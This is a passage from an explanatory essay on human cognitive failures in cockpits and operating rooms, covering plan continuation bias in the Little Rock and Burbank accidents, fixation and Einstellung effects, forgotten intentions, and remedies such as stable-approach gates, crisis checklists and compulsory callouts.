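Pilots were also more likely to fly through a storm after dark, when they were following another aircraft, and when they were more than 15 minutes late. Flight 1420 was late, near its destination and flying in the dark. There was no clear difference between airlines. In *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) called the frequency of these encounters near airports a "surprising fact".

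### Why a crew carries on

Orasanu and Martin proposed four causes of plan continuation: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals, and a failure to think through the consequences. Berman and Dismukes added another cause, workload that builds on itself. Most of the evidence comes from accident reports, which can show that an explanation fits a case but seldom that it is correct.

Little Rock fits the ambiguity explanation well, because no single message told the crew that the storm had reached the airport. They had to work it out from the view, the radar and wind reports spread over a quarter of an hour. The first windshear alert alone contained nine items (a place, a direction and a speed for each of three readings), and Dismukes puts the usual limit of working memory at seven. The aircraft's weather radar covers only the area ahead, so the crew lost a clear picture of the storm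 for about seven minutes when they turned away to line up with the other end of the runway. They also believed the storm was some 15 miles away, and people who expect one situation are less likely to notice signs of another.

At Burbank the warnings were loud and continuous, so ambiguity seems a weaker explanation. Berman and Dismukes reply that the extra height and speed were obvious, but it was not obvious whether the crew still had time to lose them. No airliner's displays showed where the aircraft would stop, so the pilots had to estimate it from speed, height, thrust and drag while flying a steep descent. This is a fair point about the start of the descent, but it is less persuasive about the last few hundred feet, where the captain knew he was outside the limits and had a simple rule to follow.

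When the captain of flight 1420 heard that visibility along the runway was 3,000 feet, he said they couldn't land on that. The first officer told him the minimum was 2,400 feet, and the captain was satisfied. They had discussed the crosswind limit in the same way. The first officer had briefed part of the go-around procedure, but the recording has no discussion of what they would do if the storm reached the airport before they did. Dismukes describes the crew as dealing with tactics (whether they could legally land) and neglecting strategy (whether to continue at all).

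Workload made it harder to reconsider the approach. The crew accepted a short approach to save time, which left them less time for their other tasks. The first officer remembered "how fast and compressed everything seemed to happen". He lowered the landing gear, the first item in the second half of the landing checklist, but the pilots never finished the rest. The captain forgot to call for the final flap setting until the first officer asked about it. At Burbank, too, the late descent left the crew with more to do and less time to judge whether the approach was working. Stress probably narrowed both crews' attention further.

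Both pilots of flight 1420 had also been awake for at least 16 hours. In the 1994 review, crews awake for about 13 hours made 40 percent more errors than crews awake for about five. The additional errors were mainly in procedures and decisions, and aircraft handling did not decline to match. The comparison included only six crews in each group.

Overload explains the crew's last three minutes at Little Rock better than it explains their earlier choices. When they asked for the other end of the runway, they were still about 8 miles out and had time to consider waiting. By the end, the workload they had created made it harder to decide whether to wait.

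### Schedules, rules and losses

Airlines want their flights to be safe, punctual and cheap, and these goals can conflict. Crews running late are more likely to fly through storms, which is some of the best evidence that punctuality affects their decisions. But widespread storms may have both delayed these flights and left their crews with fewer clear routes. At Little Rock, the NTSB found no evidence that the prospect of an even longer working day affected the decision to land.

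Berman and Dismukes suspect that pilots bend rules more readily when the company phrases them as suggestions. American's manual fits this explanation, because it told pilots to call out when the aircraft strayed from the approach path but did not say how far off it had to be before they must go around. However, Southwest's manual said that a go-around "must begin" when the aircraft was not properly set up, and its crew landed anyway, so vague rules can't fully explain why crews continue.

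The way people see losses may also matter. People tend to accept a small chance of disaster to avoid a smaller loss that is certain. A go-around means a certain loss of time and fuel, while continuing will probably lead to no loss. O'Hare and Smitheram tested this idea in 1995 with pilots on a simulated cross-country flight. Pilots who viewed the decision in terms of possible gains were less likely to press on into worsening weather than those who viewed it in terms of possible losses.

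### What 500 safe landings can prove

A pilot who has often continued in doubtful conditions and always landed safely may conclude that the risk is small, though a safe record proves little about the risk of a rare disaster. Orasanu and Martin cite research in which past success made people take more risks. Berman and Dismukes think pilots lower their estimate of the danger this way without noticing.

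Suppose an accident is as bad as 10,000 go-arounds, an invented ratio that is probably too low for a full airliner. If continuing the approach adds a probability p of an accident, the expected harm of that extra risk equals 10,000 × p go-arounds. Continuing is therefore better than going around only if p is below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a pilot has made 500 such landings without an accident. If the risk of an accident on each landing is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.006, or 3 in 500. At the 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only risks higher than 3 in 500, which is 60 times the break-even figure. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe landings of the same kind, far more than anyone makes in a career.

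The pilot's record would look much the same if the pilot were wrong about the risk. If the risk per landing were 1 in 1,000, ten times too high to be worth taking, 61 percent of pilots would complete 500 landings unharmed. If it were 1 in 10,000, 95 percent would. So 500 safe landings, which feel like strong evidence of safety, favor the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.6.

Pilots also learn from training, manuals and other people's accidents, and an airline can pool the records of thousands of flights. But a pilot who relies on personal experience will nearly always learn that continuing works.

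### Time already spent, or distance still to go

Dismukes and colleagues think the bias gets stronger as a flight nears its end. If it does, there are two possible reasons. Pilots may be more eager to reach a goal that is close, or they may be reluctant to waste the time and fuel they have already spent, which is known as escalation of commitment or the sunk cost effect. The two are hard to separate on an ordinary flight, because a pilot who is closer to the destination has usually also spent more time and fuel.

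The Dallas/Fort Worth figures fit both reasons, since pilots flew through 90 percent of the serious storms near their destination and 26 percent of those farther out. But unbiased pilots weighing the danger of a storm against the trouble of avoiding it would also fly through more storms near the airport. Going around a storm usually adds only a few minutes far from the airport, but on final approach it often means giving up the landing. Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview the crews, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

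A simulator experiment contradicts the sunk cost explanation. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots who were navigating by sight run into bad weather either early or late in a cross-country flight. Those who met the weather early flew longer into it before diverting and judged the conditions more optimistically. If pilots were reluctant to waste their effort, those who met it late should have pressed on further. Pilots with more flying experience turned away sooner. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that misjudging the situation mattered more than the effort already invested.

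This is better evidence about sunk cost than the radar data, because the experimenters controlled when the weather appeared. It is weaker evidence about airline crews in the last minutes of an approach, when the runway may be in sight and a go-around has to start within seconds. Being close to the destination could still affect their decisions even if the hours already flown do not.

### Is the pilot's attitude to blame?

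Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, gives a very different account of the same two accidents, based on five attitudes that the US aviation regulator teaches pilots to watch for. These are macho behavior, impulsivity, resignation, invulnerability (the belief that accidents happen only to other people), and resistance to authority. Rosser uses flight 1420 as an example of invulnerability and flight 1455 as an example of resistance to authority.

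The accident reports offer little support for this. Rosser states that the crew of flight 1420 knew the crosswind was over the limit and continued, but the NTSB thinks the first officer's mistaken readback probably hid the excess from them, at least until the second windshear alert. Colleagues described the captain as conservative and sensible. Before departure, the crew was running out of permitted working hours, so the first officer suggested that the dispatcher find another aircraft or cancel the flight.

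At Burbank, the captain asked for the full 40 degrees of flap and added that "it won't go". Rosser takes this as a sign that the captain knew he was over the speed limit for that setting. He probably did, but the 737 has a device that prevents the flaps from extending fully until the aircraft slows down, so the remark may only describe how the system works. A first officer who had flown with the captain said he followed company procedures.

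Rosser cites a study of 50 fatal accidents in private flying, in which pilots with several hazardous attitudes made five times as many poor decisions. The reasoning may also be circular, because the researchers identified both the attitudes and the decisions from the accident reports. If they inferred a reckless attitude from a reckless decision, the two were bound to appear together.

One of Rosser's other cases is harder to explain as inattention. Empire Airlines flight 8284 was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in freezing drizzle when the flaps stuck unevenly and the stall warning sounded. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether she should go around. He told her to keep descending, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. She had raised the alternative at the right moment, so the captain did not simply fail to think of it. He may have misjudged the danger, or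 thought a go-around with uneven flaps was riskier than continuing.

Accident investigators now use the term "plan continuation bias" themselves. In January 2020 a helicopter flying under visual flight rules entered cloud near Calabasas, California, and crashed, killing all nine people on board. The official report, published in 2021, listed the pilot's plan continuation bias among the contributing factors, along with pressure he had probably put on himself to complete the flight. Because the pilot had died, investigators had to infer his state of mind from his actions. Used this way, the term describes a pattern of behavior but doesn't show which of the possible causes produced it.

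### Reading an accident backwards

Anyone who knows that flight 1420 crashed can pick out the messages that pointed to the crash, but the crew had to interpret them one at a time, mixed in with everything else. Dismukes and colleagues try to correct for this hindsight bias with a principle they call "local rationality", which holds that experts do what seems reasonable given what they know at that moment. They also point out that other crews who made the same choice just before an accident may have been unharmed.

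Outcomes depend partly on luck. The NTSB calculated that with raised spoilers and correct use of reverse thrust, flight 1420 would have stopped with about 700 feet of runway to spare. The same decision to land might then have ended safely. A downburst with gusts of 76 knots struck the airport just after the accident, and the flight could have flown into it if it had run less than two minutes later. Orasanu and Martin point out that the result is a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because good decisions can end badly and poor ones can end well. They had data only on accidents, and they suggested looking for the same patterns in reports of incidents that ended safely.

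Continuing is also usually reasonable, because crews plan approaches they expect to work, and most do. Breaking off has its own risks. Dismukes notes that by the end, either a landing or a go-around would have put flight 1420 in the middle of a thunderstorm. But the published procedure would have turned the aircraft east, away from the downburst.

It is fairer to judge a crew by what they could have known than by the outcome. On that basis, the case against the Southwest crew is strong, because the captain knew the limits, knew he was outside them and had a rule for what to do. The case against the American crew is weaker until the second windshear alert and fairly strong after it. The NTSB judged that "some flight crews" would have stopped earlier, but it gave no numbers. Rhoda and Pawlak's data are more useful on this point because they include every flight in the area, whatever the outcome.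 Most crews near the airport flew into thunderstorms, as the crew of flight 1420 did.

This could mean that most crews are biased, or that most of them judged correctly that they could get through. Safe landings can't show which is true, for the same reason that 500 of them prove so little. Researchers could learn more by giving pilots the conditions at Little Rock at 11:48 p.m. and asking half whether they would start an approach and half whether they would continue one already under way. A large difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that the existing plan was affecting their judgment.

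Some of the gap would have nothing to do with bias, though, because US rules allowed a crew already on the final approach to continue down to 200 feet after visibility fell below the minimum. When the controller reported such a drop to flight 1420, the captain answered that they were "established on the final".

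## Diagnoses, facts and intentions that fail to come to mind

If the Southwest captain at Burbank did not think of the go-around rule during the approach, he failed to retrieve it from memory. People can also fail to retrieve a diagnosis, or a plan to do something later. Most of the evidence on diagnoses comes from anesthesia, and most on forgotten plans comes from aviation.

### Staying with the wrong diagnosis

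In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation error, in which a person keeps believing an explanation that the evidence no longer supports. Suppose a patient's oxygen level is falling because mucus has blocked the breathing tube.

- "This and nothing else": the doctor treats the patient for asthma, sees no improvement, and treats for asthma again.
- "Everything but that": the doctor suspects asthma, then a collapsed lung, then a faulty machine, and never thinks of the tube.
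- "Everything is OK": the doctor decides that the oxygen sensor has slipped, and carries on.

Sensors do slip, so a doctor who blames a reading on a slipped sensor may be right, but it is a mistake to keep that explanation after other signs contradict it.

In *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, Gaba and DeAnda gave 19 trainees five staged emergencies, including a kinked drip line, a disconnected breathing circuit and a cardiac arrest. In *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation* (1990), DeAnda and Gaba reviewed recordings of 19 such sessions for problems that were not in the script. They found 132, about seven per session. They classed 27 (20.5 percent) as fixation errors, 87 as other human errors and four as equipment failures, and could not explain the other 14. No session had more than three fixation errors.

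Experienced doctors also make these errors. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), ten trainees, ten teaching staff and ten private practitioners treated emergencies on a computer screen, and 63 percent failed to revise a plan when the signs did not fit it. Some of the participants' other errors look more like ignorance. Only 30 percent managed a cardiac arrest according to the guidelines, and the time since a person's last resuscitation course was an important predictor of whether they did.

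### A blocked tube and 39 doctors

The blocked breathing tube comes from a study by Jenny Rudolph, which *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes in detail. Rudolph asked 39 advanced trainees to take over the anesthesia of a simulated 29-year-old woman who urgently needed an appendectomy. Her oxygen level then began to fall because mucus was blocking the tube. Trainees learn about such blockages, and the case contained evidence against every other explanation. Rudolph tracked the diagnoses and treatments that the trainees mentioned aloud, reviewed the videos with them, and sorted the trainees into four groups. The table gives group averages, except in the columns that count people.

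| Group | Trainees | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favorite | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Trainees who fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

Nine trainees found the right diagnosis, and seven fixed the problem. The fixated trainees considered nearly four diagnoses each but kept returning to one. The "vagabonds" considered more diagnoses than the other trainees, so a longer list of possibilities would not have helped them. They dropped each diagnosis before testing it properly, much like the doctor in the "everything but that" pattern.

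Rudolph formed the groups after seeing the sessions, partly from the same behavior that the table counts, so the grouping itself creates some of the contrast between the rows. It does not affect the overall result that 32 of 39 trainees failed to fix a problem they had learned about. In her dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) attributes such failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than to weak technical knowledge. That fits a failure of retrieval, although having learned about blockages in training is weaker evidence of knowledge than answering a direct question about them.

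Morrison and colleagues propose a loop that would produce fixation. The more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, which keeps the diagnosis plausible for longer. In an example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, a doctor thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the patient has asthma. Three readings then arrive, each twice as likely if the patient does not have asthma. At full weight, each reading halves the odds, which end at 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance of asthma. At half strength, each reading divides the odds by only 1.41 (the square root of 2), and they end at about 1.4 to 1, or 59 percent, so the doctor still thinks asthma is more likely than not.

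Morrison and colleagues also conclude that problem solvers need some of this self-reinforcement. That is reasonable, because a doctor who gave up every diagnosis at the first doubt would never test one properly.

### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On March 29, 2005, Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England for a routine sinus operation. Her husband, Martin, later asked the clinic for a review. Harmer carried it out on the condition that he would not apportion blame, and reported it in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (2005).

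Once she was unconscious, the medical team could not fit a laryngeal mask, which sits in the throat and carries air to the lungs. They could hardly get air into her by other means, and they could not see her larynx to pass a breathing tube. Her oxygen saturation fell to 40 percent. Doctors call this "can't intubate, can't ventilate", and the last resort in the emergency guidelines for it is to open the windpipe through the front of the neck. Two senior anesthesiologists and a senior ear, nose and throat surgeon kept trying to place a tube instead. She died 13 days later.

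At least one of the three specialists very probably knew the emergency procedure. They may have been so absorbed in placing the tube that it never came to mind. Or they may have thought of it but expected the next attempt with the tube to work, or hesitated to cut into the neck of a healthy woman who had come in for minor surgery. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, has said in talks that a nurse fetched the equipment for opening the windpipe and told the doctors it was there. If they took this in, forgetting is a weaker explanation, but if they were too absorbed to hear her, the failure was partly one of attention.

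### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Psychologists can use puzzles to test whether people would think of a better idea if they hadn't had the first one, which nobody can do by rerunning a medical emergency. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. After several puzzles like this, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many people worked out 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 and overlooked 23 − 3. When he set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, many said it was impossible, though people who had not done the earlier puzzles solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word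 for a mental set or attitude.

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report a chess version in which strong players were asked to find the quickest win in a position. They all soon found a "smothered mate", a well-known sequence that took five moves, but the position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. Weaker players saw only this second position. The table gives the share of players who found the shorter mate.

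| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | | 0% |

The familiar idea reduced Candidate Masters to the level of average players, a drop of three standard deviations. A player normally has almost no chance of losing to someone that much weaker. Half the International Masters still found the short mate. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, the fuller account of this experiment, also suggests that the effect weakens as skill increases.

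The bishop experiment is good evidence that the players had the knowledge they needed. The effect also lasted after the researchers had ruled out the smothered mate. Players who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the second, compared with 37 seconds for equally skilled players who had not seen the first.

For *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers recorded the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters. The players given the first position said they were looking for something quicker than the smothered mate, but their eyes stayed on the squares involved in it, and none of them found the short mate. The other group had a position where the smothered mate was impossible, and all of them found the short mate. One player insisted that the problem must have been a different one the first time, without the short mate.

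Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, so a search that feels open-minded keeps finding support for it. Only five players were given the position with both solutions, according to Scientific American, and all of them saw the same one. The eye movements also can't establish whether the players missed the short mate because they were not looking at its squares, or did not look at those squares because the idea had not occurred to them.

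Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye tracking with 17 experts and 17 club players, using new positions. In one position, a familiar attacking move was good but a move elsewhere on the board was better. Eight experts and eight club players chose the familiar move. All 16 kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered, while the nine experts who found the better move gradually looked away from it.

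This supports the finding about eye movements more strongly than the finding that one idea blocks another. Sheridan and Reingold did not test a version of the position without the familiar move, so some of the eight experts might have missed the better move anyway. Two of those experts and four of the club players had also miscalculated, thinking the familiar move led to checkmate.

In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most of the club players didn't either. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder shows players their idea is wrong, while a merely good move gives them no reason to keep searching. In an operating room, a treatment that helps a little may likewise give clinicians no reason to keep searching. However, only one position tested a good familiar move, and every player saw it before the blunders, so the comparison needs repeating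 with more positions.

### Intentions that need a reminder

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention at a later moment. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski identify three features: a person intends to do something when circumstances allow, other activities fill the delay, and the person gets no explicit prompt when the moment comes.

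In 1991, a controller at Los Angeles International Airport told a commuter aircraft to wait on runway 24L while she cleared other aircraft to cross the runway's far end. One of the other crews was on the wrong radio frequency, which caused delays. The controller forgot to clear the commuter aircraft for takeoff and cleared another aircraft to land on the same runway. The collision destroyed both aircraft and killed 34 people. Dismukes and Nowinski think she could almost certainly have described her plan for the waiting aircraft if someone had asked.

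On March 2, 1994, the crew of Continental Airlines flight 795 abandoned a takeoff at LaGuardia at high speed because their airspeed indicators were giving strange readings, and the MD-82 ran off the runway. Airspeed indicators rely on probes outside the aircraft, which can freeze in cold, wet weather. The crew had not switched on the probe heating, a routine step before takeoff. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, Dismukes examines 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that the NTSB attributed at least partly to crew error. He counts this among five in which a forgotten routine step was pivotal. Two other crews took off without setting the flaps and slats, and one landed with the wheels up after leaving the hydraulic pumps on the wrong setting. In the fifth accident, at Little Rock, the crew had not armed the spoilers.

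These pilots had carried out the same steps on thousands of flights. Practice can make such a step easier to forget when something disturbs the routine, because experienced pilots don't form a new intention each time, and finishing one action prompts the next. For example, many airlines have their crews set the flaps right after the engine-start checklist. If there is slush on the taxiway, the crew may wait to set them until they reach the runway, long after the checklist that normally prompts them.

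### What pilots forget

In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports about airline operations, a random fifth of those that airline staff and others submitted to a voluntary US incident-reporting system in 2001. They found 105 that described memory errors, 75 of them by pilots. In 74 of those 75, pilots forgot to do something they had intended to do. In the other, a crew remembered another crew's clearance as its own. The researchers sorted the 74 by what seemed to be the main cause.

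| Main cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate cue | 27 | Landing without clearance because the crew never changed to the tower's frequency |
| Forgetting to monitor | 19 | Climbing past the assigned altitude while dealing with a failed instrument |
| Habit | 14 | Flying the usual route after accepting a change to it |
| Poorly formed intention | 14 | Changing runways but leaving the heading set for the old one |

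Thirteen crews landed without clearance. Approach controllers usually tell a crew to contact the tower immediately, but in 12 of these cases they had told the crew to wait until it was closer to the airport. The researchers did not know how common such delayed instructions were. If half of all crews received them, those crews would have been 12 times as likely as the others to forget to contact the tower. If only a tenth did, they would have been about 100 times as likely. Most of the crews noticed the mistake soon after landing, when they went to change to the ground controller's frequency and were reminded by finding the radio still on the approach controller's.

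Pilots may forget facts more often than the figure of 74 out of 75 suggests. Reporting an incident gives them some protection from penalties, so they have more reason to report a landing without clearance than a moment's trouble recalling a radio frequency, which they can look up. Dismukes and Nowinski conclude only that forgotten intentions are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable than forgotten facts, or some combination of these.

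In their account, an intention comes to mind in the same way as any other memory. Each memory has a level of activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has thought of it, and on what they are attending to now. The most active memory comes to mind. The task in progress has an advantage because it directs attention to things connected with it, which keep it active. The more things a person associates with a cue, the less the cue activates each of them, which may be why unfamiliar words such as "bole" were better reminders than common words in one experiment.

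Other psychologists think that people have to watch for the right moment to carry out an intention, which takes attention away from whatever else they are doing. Dismukes and Nowinski accept that people sometimes do this, but doubt that anyone can keep it up for long in a busy job.

### Interrupted in the middle of a task

Rahul Dodhia and Dismukes compared five conditions in an experiment on interruptions. Volunteers answered blocks of exam-style questions, and occasionally a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. Their instructions were to press a key to return to the interrupted block and finish it before moving on. Afterwards, they could describe this rule correctly, so they had not misunderstood it.

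| Condition | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| Abrupt interruption, then 2.5 seconds before the next block | 48% |
| Four-second reminder to return, as the interruption begins | 65% |
| Four-second blank screen, as the interruption begins | 65% |
| "End of interruption" message before the next block | 90% |
| Pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next block, with a countdown | 88% |

The reminder at the start of the interruption worked no better than a blank screen, so its benefit probably came from the extra time, in which people could register that they were leaving something unfinished. Help was more effective at the end of the interruption, when people needed to act. The message may have worked because it was nearly an instruction, but the long pause, which did not mention the interruption, worked almost as well. People seem to have forgotten partly because the next block took up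 their attention before they had a chance to think.

### Forgotten, or never noticed?

In that experiment, nothing on the screen showed that a block was unfinished, so the volunteers can't have overlooked a visible sign. Some radiologists, however, looked straight at a gorilla without noticing it, though they needed no special knowledge to recognize that it didn't belong in a lung. Many real cases fall between these two.

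*Management of a “Can Intubate, Can’t Ventilate” Airway Post-tracheostomy* (Madrid, Alvarado Gil and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which doctors noticed the evidence but misread it. A 36-year-old patient's breathing tube had gone into the tissue beside the windpipe. The doctors noticed that no carbon dioxide was coming back through the tube and that they could hear no breath sounds, but at first they blamed a severe spasm of the airways. The mistake was partly understandable, because the tube had appeared to pass between the vocal cords. They examined the airway with a camera only after air had begun to collect under the skin, and the patient died.

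Medical definitions of fixation tend to blur the difference. The French health authority, Haute Autorité de Santé (2023), describes professionals so focused on a goal that they miss warning signs entirely, which would be a failure to notice. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) defines the error as concentrating on one aspect of a case at the expense of more relevant ones, which is closer to cognitive tunneling. Neither description fits the doctors who blamed a spasm. If a hospital counted all three problems as fixation, it could not tell whether its staff needed clearer displays or better ways of questioning a diagnosis.

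The NASA figures have the same weakness. Nowinski and colleagues count the 19 failures to monitor as memory errors, because a pilot has to remember to look at the altimeter. But when a first officer climbs past the assigned altitude while hunting for a switch, the cause could equally be tunneling. Excluding those 19 reports leaves 55 forgotten intentions.

At Los Angeles, the controller may have forgotten her plan partly because haze and glare made it hard to see. A clear view of the commuter aircraft on the runway might have reminded her. At LaGuardia, the crew may never have thought of the heating switch, or one of the pilots may have glanced at it and seen the position he expected. The heating would have been off in either case.

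## What reduces these failures in cockpits and operating rooms

A reminder would probably have helped the crew at LaGuardia if they had forgotten to turn on the probe heating, but perhaps not if a pilot had misread the switch. A remedy that works is therefore evidence for the mechanism it targets, though the evidence is weaker if the remedy does several things at once.

### Limits fixed in advance

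Airlines try to prevent plan continuation by deciding beforehand when a crew must abandon a landing, so that the crew can check the approach against set criteria instead of making a judgment under pressure. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, and set up for landing by a fixed height, which pilots call a gate. Common guidelines put the gate at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable at the gate, or becomes unstable below it, the crew should go around.

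Crews mostly ignore the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, give figures that imply 350 to 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000, of which crews break off only 10 to 20. A couple of airlines said off the record that their compliance was close to 100 percent. If that is accurate, how an airline responds when crews land from unstable approaches matters a great deal.

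Blajev and Curtis also report a survey of 2,340 pilots. About half had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots one of the two events to describe. Pilots describing a landing rated their knowledge of the aircraft's limits as highly as those describing a go-around (4.8 against 4.7 on a six-point scale). But they rated the situation much less risky (2.4 against 4.2), and 46 percent of them said they had discussed going around.

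Not knowing the limits is therefore a poor explanation, and in nearly half the cases so is forgetting them. Misjudging the risk fits better, though pilots probably remember an approach as less dangerous after landing safely. The events also differed, as pilots who went around were more likely to report windshear (20 against 13 percent) and a poor view of the runway (19 against 10 percent).

The UK Civil Aviation Authority reports in its safety notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that more crews are now landing from unstable approaches. It estimates that a hard landing, tail strike or other adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely after such an approach. Bad weather may explain some of that difference, since it can upset both the approach and the landing.

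Blajev and Curtis calculate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They start from a study in which a go-around would have prevented 83 percent of runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the runway during takeoff or landing. Excursions are a third of accidents, so that finding alone accounts for about 27 percent. The 54 percent figure assumes that go-arounds would prevent 83 percent of every kind of approach and landing accident, as another analysis they cite suggests. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, so a stability check at the approach gate would not have caught them.

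Going around has risks too. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. This risk is part of a disagreement about how strict the rule should be. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes want airlines to publish, train and check the criteria as hard rules. Blajev and Curtis think a single rule for all runways and weather makes pilots cynical, and they would allow some guided exceptions. For example, a crew that must normally touch down within seven seconds of reaching the runway could agree on ten seconds if the runway is long and dry. They would have to agree before starting the descent, so they would still have the main advantage of a fixed limit, which is that it is chosen before they are close enough to landing to be tempted to continue.

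### Crisis cards and checklists

Checklists can help teams remember what to do in an emergency, which is a different problem from being willing to stop. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated crises. According to NEJM Clinician, these included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest. Each team handled half of its crises with written checklists and half from memory. Teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them, and every team did better with them. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that teams working from memory took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions on a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm.

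Because the same teams worked with and without the checklist, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The result fits well with teams knowing the steps but failing to recall them, though a checklist can also teach a step that nobody on the team knew. Asking each team to list the steps in a quiet room beforehand would distinguish these explanations. The trial measured steps completed in a simulation, not patient survival.

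A crisis checklist helps only after the team has recognized the crisis. The trainees in Rudolph's study who kept returning to one wrong diagnosis might have picked up the wrong card. A card listing every common cause of low oxygen would have helped them more, because it would have included a blocked tube.

Hospitals also use checklists in routine surgery to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after eight hospitals in different countries introduced one. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists, a change that could be due to chance. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements may explain some of the fall in the first. The eight hospitals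 may also have used the checklist more thoroughly because a research team was helping them, while many Ontario hospitals may have adopted it mainly because the province required them to report on its use.

Crews also tend to skip checklists when they are most useful. Berman and Dismukes observe that overloaded crews drop checklists and monitoring first, while they keep flying the aircraft and talking on the radio. They also think a checklist becomes less effective after many repetitions, and they advise pilots to slow down and touch each item as they check it. Touching the item might help a pilot who would otherwise see what they expected, but it won't help a crew that is too overloaded to start the checklist.

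### A second person who speaks up

A colleague can catch an error only by noticing it and speaking up. The first officer at Burbank noticed the problem but said nothing.

In the go-around survey, 56 percent of pilots describing a go-around recalled somebody urging the crew to go around, compared with 13 percent of those describing a landing. If these shares hold for all unstable approaches and crews go around in 3 percent of them, 1,000 such approaches would include 30 go-arounds and 970 landings. Somebody would have urged a go-around in 17 of the 30 and 126 of the 970. Crews would therefore go around in 17 of the 143 approaches where somebody urged it, or 12 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent of the others.

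Speaking up may make a go-around several times more likely, but most crews would still land. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because pilots are more likely to remember advice they followed.

The survey results are a reason to doubt that training first officers to be bolder would be enough. Pilots describing a landing rated their general willingness to challenge colleagues about as highly as those describing a go-around (5.0 against 4.9). Blajev and Curtis put more weight on the calls that procedures require. Under many procedures the monitoring pilot speaks only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that the pilot is afraid to mention it. If a call is compulsory on every approach, the other pilot can treat silence as a warning.

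They also recommend calling out facts instead of opinions. A junior pilot may find it easier to say that the speed is 40 knots too high than that the captain should give up. The Civil Aviation Authority's notice also asks airlines to define both the call and the response to it. These changes seem well suited to what happened at Burbank, but the survey did not test them, so it can't show how much they would help.

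In *Error Management Training* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004), 14 experienced instructors and check captains described how they catch errors. They recommended cross-checking, watching for any departure from the expected flight path, and assuming that errors will happen. These recommendations are expert opinion, not test results. Crews do have plenty of room to improve, since in observations of normal flights they made one to five errors per flight and failed to detect up to half of them.

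A second observer may be most useful if they have a different job from the first. Two pilots who both want to land can overlook the same thing. For errors caused by inattentional blindness, Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people whose different expectations or goals would make the missed object seem relevant or at least possible.

### Interrupting the display

A person who is tunneling may also miss warning lights and sounds. Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues in Toulouse instead tried removing whatever the person was staring at and putting the warning in its place.

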